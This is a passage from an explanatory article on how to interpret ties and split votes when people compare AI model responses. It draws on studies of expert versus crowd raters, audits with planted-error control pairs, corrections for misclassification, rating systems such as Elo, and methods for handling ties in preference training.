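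LMArena attributes the wider gap to experts' higher standards. But the experts also voted on different prompts, so they did not judge the same pairs. The two models might be equally good at everyday questions and differ only on hard ones, in which case both rankings would be right.

Some results suggest that the prompts matter. Models that reason at length before they answer gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. Such reasoning could well help more on harder questions. But Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without the extra reasoning and 52 with it, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

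Arena could separate the two causes by showing experts the responses to general prompts and other visitors the responses to expert prompts. If experts also rated Opus and Grok about equal on general prompts, it would be more plausible that the two models really are equally good on them. If other visitors preferred Opus on expert prompts as strongly as experts do, the wider gap would come from the prompts.

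### When professional translators overturned a tie

In machine translation, experts have found differences that other raters missed. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, because bilingual crowd workers' scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had professional translators and non-experts compare the same translations. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, combined those results with results from a second experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

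In the first experiment, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences. The translators clearly preferred the human version to the machine's. The researchers leaned the same way, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. Agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.254 for the translators and 0.13 for the researchers. With only five raters, some of the difference between the groups could come from the individual raters.

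Professional translators also missed the difference when they saw too little of the text. The second experiment asked which version conveyed the meaning better.

| What professional translators saw | Prefer machine | Tie | Prefer human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) argues that raters' sensitivity depends on how researchers set up the evaluation. The raters' small preference for the machine on single sentences could easily be chance, but their preference for the human translator on whole articles was statistically significant. In one article, the machine translated a festival's name correctly in the headline and then called it the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next sentence, an inconsistency that is hard to miss when the sentences appear together. An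 expert who re-judges a chatbot's response should likewise see the whole conversation and any files that came with it.

A count of errors supports the translators' verdict. One of the researchers, who is bilingual, examined 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The machine made at least one error in 118 of them, and the human translator in 81.

Some of the apparent parity may have been real. Half of the Chinese texts in the original test had been translated from English, and translated texts tend to use simpler language. On those texts, the five raters' judgments showed no significant difference between the human and machine translations. An evaluator who re-judges only one kind of prompt could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other kinds.

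*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner test of expertise. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. These are the average scores for Chinese to English.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Second human translation | 5.03 | 4.29 |
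| Highest-scoring machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |

Crowd workers saw practically no difference between the best machine and the human translators, while professionals put both human translations ahead of every machine. Professionals rated each passage three times and crowd workers only once, but the averages cover 2,000 passages, so noise in individual ratings can't explain the disagreement. In a separate English–German test, crowd workers ranked a deliberately reworded human translation fifth, while professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

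They also had professionals mark every error and grade its severity, and the human translations again came first. Marking errors takes longer than giving a single score, but it makes raters justify a low score and leaves a record that other experts can check.

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) questions claims based on about 730,000 judgments because the judges were crowd workers and machine-translation researchers rather than professional translators. All these studies show how a tie can mislead, but they cover systems from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models translate.

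### How often experts agree with one another

Experts disagree often enough that one expert's verdict can't be treated as the correct answer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, taking over an hour per comparison on average. On the half-credit scale that Petrov and colleagues used for proofs, two experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 54.5% expected from guessing with 30% ties.

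Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. Part of the increase is due to chance. If two experts each prefer the human's work 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs even if their verdicts on individual pairs are unrelated. If each prefers it 50% of the time, they will agree on only 50% of pairs. Expert agreement can therefore fall as models catch up with people, even if the experts remain just as perceptive.

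Experts may also recognise which model produced a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a low opinion of a model could mark down its work without finding any fault in it.

HealthBench, a test of medical answers, provides a larger sample of physicians' judgments on whether a response met a given criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians would disagree on about 35% of cases if their verdicts were unrelated. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, reports moderate agreement between two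 physicians on 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the prompt left out information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. An evaluator should therefore supply any missing facts before concluding that experts hold different standards, but this might not remove much disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

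Experts are likely to agree less on the pairs that most need a second opinion. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts labelling texts by written rules agreed 93% of the time when language models gave the same label, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Jha found that the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, compared with the 66.5% expected if both had voted at random in a 35/30/35 split.

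Two groups of experts can also reach opposite conclusions. Jha compared the creators of another dataset, MT-Bench, with experts they had recruited. Even where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items. That is close to the 9.2% for experts and crowd workers in MultiPref, so a reversal by experts does not by itself show that the first raters were wrong.

The experts can compare notes, but only after voting separately, because an expert who defers to a colleague before voting adds no independent evidence. If one lawyer missed the invented notice period, the other can point it out, and that may settle the disagreement. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be a difference in taste or professional standards.

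### Experts have tastes of their own

Experts may agree on a winner because they share a taste that ordinary users don't have. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers with postgraduate training and 516 general readers to choose between short pieces by people and by AI. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the writers judged the human piece better written roughly three times out of four. General readers chose the AI's piece 50–62% of the time, depending on the model.

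The trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did (kappas of 0.41 and 0.08). As a group, the general readers leaned the opposite way from the writers, so at least some of them noticed differences and valued them differently. A developer who saw only the writers' verdicts might mistake this difference in taste for an inability to recognise good prose. The writers disliked pieces that an AI detector flagged, partly because those pieces contained more clichés, but whether clichés make a story worse depends on its audience.

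The researchers then trained a model on each author's books. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing, at rates of 58% among the trained writers and 70% among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which seems to use the same comparisons, reports that the gap between the groups' majority verdicts on quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had communication experts and crowd workers rate how well one person supported another in conversation. Where the experts called a response dismissive, at least one crowd worker in 48% of conversations said it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

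One such response began, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts objected that it dismissed the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed that it was dismissive, but the others said it validated the person, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. Crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 qualities in the study, perhaps because they rewarded good intentions.

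In one of the study's datasets, the people who had sought support also rated how the responses made them feel. The crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six of nine qualities, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support seekers may both have rated generously, which would make their ratings look alike. Still, support seekers' ratings should count for more than experts' on whether they feel understood, while experts are the better judges of whether a response follows good counselling practice.

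A second vote can help here too, as in the example about London's weather. If readers still like a phrase after learning from the experts that it is a cliché, that suggests their preference is a matter of taste.

### Practice, shared blind spots and newer models

Practice with AI output can matter as much as formal credentials. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether a person or an AI had written each article. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first round and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. Four people who seldom or never used it for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%. These four did little better than guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

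The frequent users had no special training for the task, but their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles across five rounds. The result may overstate how well frequent users do in general, because the researchers found one excellent detector and then recruited four people with similar backgrounds. Recognising AI text is also a different skill from judging its quality. Even so, a lawyer who has read hundreds of AI-written contracts may know better than an equally qualified colleague where they tend to go wrong. The evaluator can plant errors to find out which lawyers catch more.

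Experts with the same training may overlook the same errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a tied pair hides an error. Each expert catches 70% of such errors and otherwise calls a tie. If both experts call a tie and their misses are independent, the chance of a hidden error falls to about 8%. If they always miss the same errors, it falls only to 23%, because the second expert's vote adds no information. Experts from different specialities or workplaces are more likely to miss different errors.

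An expert's skill can also become outdated when a new model appears. One of the five frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 87–100% of AI articles in the first three rounds. When the articles came from OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, the same person caught 16.7%, because they relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The other four still caught at least 90%. An evaluator who tested experts on last year's models should test them again on errors from current models, especially before treating their ties as evidence of equal quality.

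## Combining the tests, and what to do with each kind of tie

Each test rules out only some explanations for a tie or a split vote. The table shows each test's expected result when only one of the three readings applies.

| Reading | Same pair again | Reasons for votes | Control pairs | Checkable answers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parity | Raters who pick a side switch as often as they repeat | No reason points to a real difference in quality | Raters catch planted errors, and tie about as often as on harmless rewrites | Both right, or both equally wrong | Call a tie |
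| Difference of taste | Raters repeat their own choice but disagree with one another | Reasons are true but favour different qualities | Raters catch planted errors, but tie less often than on harmless rewrites | Both right, or both equally wrong | Find no error, and may split too |
| Failure to discriminate | Raters who pick a side switch as often as they repeat | Nobody mentions the error, or some reasons are false | Raters often miss planted errors of the same kind | Only one is right, and the votes don't favour it | Agree on a winner and can name the error |

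Repeating the ratings can't distinguish equal quality from a missed error, and neither can written reasons if nobody mentions the error. Planted errors show whether raters can see that kind of error, but not whether a particular pair contains one.

Two responses that pass the same check may still differ in style, or one may have a flaw that the check doesn't cover. Experts may miss the same error that the first raters missed, or agree on a winner because they have similar tastes.

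### A worked audit

Control pairs can also show roughly how many ties in a large set are cases where raters missed a difference in quality. In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer mixes identical pairs and planted-error pairs into a batch of ordinary pairs of model responses, called natural pairs. Raters call a tie on 45% of the natural pairs, 80% of the identical pairs and 30% of the planted-error pairs.

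Let e be the share of natural pairs that are equal in quality. If raters treat equal natural pairs like identical pairs, and unequal ones like planted-error pairs, then:

0.45 = 0.80e + 0.30(1 − e)

e = (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

So 30% of the natural pairs are equal in quality. Raters tie on 80% of these, which accounts for 24 percentage points of the 45% overall tie rate. The other 70% of pairs differ in quality, and raters tie on 30% of them, which accounts for the remaining 21 points. About 47% of the ties (21 out of 45) are therefore on pairs that differ in quality.

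If raters had tied on only 10% of the planted-error pairs, the equal share would be 50%, and only 11% of the ties would be on pairs that differ in quality. The tie rate on natural pairs is 45% in both cases.

| Tie rate on equal pairs | Tie rate on pairs with a difference | Natural pairs that are equal | Ties that hide a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 47% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
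| 80% | 40% | 12.5% | 78% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as visible as natural differences. If raters tie on 30% of planted-error pairs but on 40% of natural pairs with a difference, the correct figure is 78%, not 47%. Planted errors that are too obvious therefore make ties look like stronger evidence of equal quality than they are.

Identical pairs can bias the estimate the other way. Raters often recognise identical texts, so they may tie on 80% of identical pairs but on only 60% of ordinary equal pairs. In that case, 33% of the ties are on pairs that differ in quality. Rewrites that don't change quality give a better baseline.

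#### Checking the estimate with experts

The developer can check the estimate by having experts re-judge a random sample of the ties. Suppose the experts name the better response in 90% of pairs that differ in quality, and name a winner in 10% of equal pairs. Out of 100 ties, they should name a winner in about 47 if the first estimate is right, and in about 19 if only 11% of ties hide a difference.

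If the experts name a winner in 65 of the 100 ties, about 69% of the tied pairs differ in quality. Raters must then be tying on about 38% of natural pairs that differ, compared with 30% of planted-error pairs, so the planted errors were too easy to spot.

#### How many votes the audit needs

Suppose the developer collected 1,000 votes on natural pairs and 200 on each kind of control pair. Even if the planted errors are realistic, the share of ties that hide a difference could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 64%. Adding 400 votes on planted-error pairs would narrow the range to 35–59%, while adding 2,000 votes on natural pairs instead would narrow it only to 30–63%.

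### The same correction in medicine

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and published in 1978, to correct for imperfect medical tests. In the audit, a tie corresponds to a positive test, an equal pair to a patient who has the disease, and the tie rate on pairs with a difference to the test's false-positive rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. A tie audit with too few planted-error pairs has the same problem.

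Edwards and colleagues also point out that an estimate below 0% or above 100% is a sign of unsuitable validation data. If raters in the worked audit had tied on 50% of planted-error pairs, the estimated share of equal pairs would be −17%, probably because the planted errors were harder to see than the natural differences.

Researchers already use the correction in AI evaluation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as right or wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is closer to a tie audit, because it estimates how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label 65,704 pairs as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly labelled 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the others. The correction assumes these rates hold for all 65,704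 pairs, just as the tie audit assumes raters treat natural pairs like the controls.

The correction becomes unreliable when the two control rates are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using it indiscriminately, because halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the variance. If raters tie on 80% of identical pairs and 78% of planted-error pairs, a one-point change in the natural tie rate moves the estimated share of equal pairs by 50 points. In that case, the developer can't estimate how many ties involve a real difference in quality, but has learned that these raters can hardly detect the planted errors.

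*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction could recover those defects from the judge's output. The paper also warns against combining error rates measured on different units. In a tie audit, this means that rates for single votes and rates for majority verdicts should not be combined. If individual raters tie on 30% of planted-error pairs, a majority of three independent raters ties on only 22%.

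### Allowing for taste

The audit sorts natural pairs into equal and different, with no category for responses that are equally good but appeal to different tastes. Raters often pick a winner on such pairs, so the formula counts many of them as having a real difference.

Suppose 30% of natural pairs are equal in every way that raters care about, 20% are equal in quality but differ in length, and 50% differ in quality. If raters tie on 30% of the pairs in each of the last two groups, the overall tie rate is still 45%, and the formula again gives 47% as the share of ties that hide a difference. The last two groups contribute 21 of the 45 points, but 6 of those 21 come from pairs that differ only in length. The share of ties that hide a difference in quality is therefore 15 out of 45, or 33%.

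A developer can detect the taste pairs by comparing how often raters repeat their own choices with how often different raters agree. Suppose raters who pick a side choose the better response nine times out of ten. On the taste pairs, which differ only in length, half the raters choose the shorter response nine times out of ten, and the other half choose the longer one just as often. Leaving out ties, raters will repeat their own choice 81% of the time, but two raters will agree only 72% of the time. Without the taste pairs, both figures would be 81%. Detecting this nine-point gap reliably would take about 360 same-rater comparisons and 360 different-rater comparisons with no tie in either verdict.

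Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, recommends the same step when a taste test comes out nearly even, because repeating the pair changes the test least.

A developer can also reduce the influence of taste by running the whole audit on accuracy alone.

### Which test to pay for first

When money is short, the developer should start with the votes already collected. Sorting ties by prompt type, running software tests, and checking answers against a key where one exists all cost little. These checks may find the error in some tied pairs without new votes.

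The developer should usually test raters on planted-error pairs and harmless rewrites next. If raters miss most of the planted errors, more votes from the same raters won't help, and the developer should spend the rest of the money on better tools, more time per pair or other raters. If raters catch most of them, the developer can send a sample of ties to experts to see whether natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

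Repeats can wait unless the vote is split, because a split is more likely to reflect differences in taste. If ten raters divide evenly over two poems, showing them the pair again will be more useful than planting a factual error.

Suppose the developer has $1,000 and pays $1 for an ordinary vote and $10 for an expert's verdict. That would cover 300 votes on planted-error pairs, 100 on harmless rewrites, and two expert verdicts on each of 30 tied pairs. With the expert error rates used earlier, the experts should name a winner in about 14 of the 30 ties if 47% of tied pairs differ in quality, and in about six if 11% do. This is enough to tell a serious problem from a small one, but not to measure its size precisely.

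### Handling ties in rankings

In Elo, a rating system from chess, the update after each comparison is:

new rating = old rating + K(y − E)

Here y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the score that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the update. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an E of 0.64. If K is 32, a draw lowers its rating by about 4.5 points and raises the opponent's by the same amount. This happens even if the prompt was so easy that both models were bound to answer it correctly.

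Tang and colleagues tested what happens if draws don't change the ratings. They went through the votes in three Arena datasets in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They still predicted draws and counted wrong predictions on them as errors.

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.1% |
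| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

The gains are small. On the dataset of models that search the web, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. But the improvement was statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases, and dropping the same number of votes at random didn't produce it. Ignoring draws also made the systems better at predicting draws.

Tang and colleagues take this as support for their view that draws come mainly from easy prompts. But the result could also occur if raters missed real differences, because a draw would then also be poor evidence that the models are equally strong. The experiment is therefore a good reason to stop treating draws as proof of equal ability, whatever causes them.

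Ignoring draws changes what a rating means. Suppose model X beats model Y on 8 prompts, loses on 2 and ties on 90. X wins 80% of the decisive votes, a lead of about 240 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win, X scores 53% and leads by only 21 points. A user with everyday questions may not care about the 240-point lead if the 90 ties come from equally good answers. A ranking that ignores draws should therefore also publish the tie rate for each match-up.

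If the audit suggests that many ties hide a difference, the ranking's publisher should mark those comparisons as undecided and have better judges look at them. The publisher will rarely know which individual ties are misleading, but can run a separate audit for each type of prompt. For example, ties may be trustworthy on simple factual questions but not on code.

When users differ in taste, more than one ranking is needed. If half the users prefer model X because it is brief and half prefer Y because it is thorough, a single score will make the models look interchangeable. Separate rankings for brevity and thoroughness would help each group choose.

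### Handling ties in training

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* notes that the developers of Llama 3 left out pairs with similar responses. In the paper's experiments, direct preference optimization (DPO) did worse when the researchers added nearly equal pairs and labelled one response in each as the winner. Versions of DPO with a separate term for ties didn't do worse with the added pairs, and they kept the trained model closer to the starting model.

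Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, developed a similar method based on the Rao–Kupper model. Let μ be the difference between the rewards that the model assigns to responses A and B, and let L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training tries to reduce these losses:

loss when A wins = −log L(μ − α)

loss for a tie = −log[(e^(2α) − 1) · L(μ − α) · L(−μ − α)]

The margin α acts as a tie threshold, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.5. The tie loss is lowest when μ is zero. If the model assigns A a higher reward than B but the label is a tie, training makes A less likely and B more likely.

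TODO usually did better than DPO, but the ties contributed little. Mistral-7B trained with TODO averaged 71.0% on six benchmarks without ties, 71.2% when ties made up 20% of the training pairs, and 67.4% when they made up 30%. In most of these experiments, a tie meant two responses with the same GPT-4 score. In one test with human votes from Arena, including ties raised TODO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%.

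#### Newer evidence on tied pairs

Later work has extended tie-aware training to other systems. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a large language model from the shopping company Shopee, trained with a reward model that classifies each response as better than, similar to or worse than a reference answer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that standard training often produces sizeable reward gaps within tied pairs, and uses a tie loss to bring these gaps close to zero.

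The benefits are inconsistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that reward models trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses were more accurate when the researchers excluded ties. But the accuracy test also excluded ties, so it did not measure whether the models could recognise equal responses.

*RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzles. Its ties were certain to be genuine, because a tie meant that two predictions had exactly the same error. Including these ties made only a small difference, sometimes improving results and sometimes not. If genuine ties add so little, a developer who doesn't know how many ties hide an error probably loses little by discarding them all.

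A safer way to use ties is to establish equality without relying on a tie vote. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark individual videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility. Five annotators agreed on 77% of pass/fail judgments and 55% of comparisons, although even unanimous annotators can miss a defect. The researchers trained the reward model to score two passing videos about equally, but did not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one might be much worse than the other. For the same reason, a "both are bad" vote on two chatbot responses does not establish that they are equally bad.

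*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a similar test for finished reward models, using questions with several correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

#### What a missed error teaches the model

If raters call a tie because they missed an error, tie-aware training pushes the model toward giving no penalty for that error. Suppose a model gives a secure program a reward one point higher than a vulnerable one, and raters call the pair a tie. With α at 0.5, the tie loss is 1.63, but it would be 1.41 if both programs got the same reward, so training shrinks a difference that was correct.

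In the code study by Liu and colleagues, about three quarters of the votes on the security pairs were ties. If a model trained with TODO's loss on many votes like these, the best-fitting reward gap would be about 0.3 in favour of the secure program. Without the ties, it would be about 2.5. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, these gaps correspond to odds of about 1.4 to 1 and 12 to 1.

If nobody notices the vulnerability, the votes contain no penalty for it. Secure code is often longer because it has to check its inputs, so if raters also like short programs, training will favour the vulnerable version. Discarding the ties avoids teaching the model that the two programs are equal, but it doesn't teach the model to write secure code. For that, the developer needs to replace the tie with the result of a security test or an expert's verdict.

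Training on differences of taste does less harm. If raters split five–five between short and long answers every time, and the developer averages their votes into a tie, the model learns to treat the two as equally good, although each user may clearly prefer one. If the developer keeps the individual votes and what each rater asked for, it can train a model that adapts to the user.

#### A tie rule that creates preferences

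Some annotation guidelines turn ties into preferences before training begins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters chose from a six-step scale without a tie option, and could separately mark both responses as invalid. If they considered two responses tied, they were told to "slightly prefer the shorter one".

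This rule puts a preference for short responses into the data even when no rater has one. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest ratings for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. If three raters all think the responses are equal, each enters a slight preference for the shorter one, and the dataset records a preference that can be used in training. If two raters slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the average is a third of a step, which rounds to zero, so the dataset records a tie and Wang and colleagues leave the pair out of reward-model training.

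The rule makes raters more consistent, and it may offset their usual bias toward long responses. But readers can't tell from the scores which slight preferences came from the rule. If the shorter response contains an error that all three raters missed, the dataset records the flawed response as the better one, which is worse than recording a tie.

Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which even the three closest ratings were more than two steps apart. They reasoned that the task might be too subjective or that raters might have missed something important. Those causes need different remedies, so it would be worth asking experts to re-judge some of the removed pairs.

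A developer who wants a model to give shorter answers can still let raters call a tie, then add a small penalty for length during training. The votes still show what raters thought, and the developer can change the penalty without collecting new votes.
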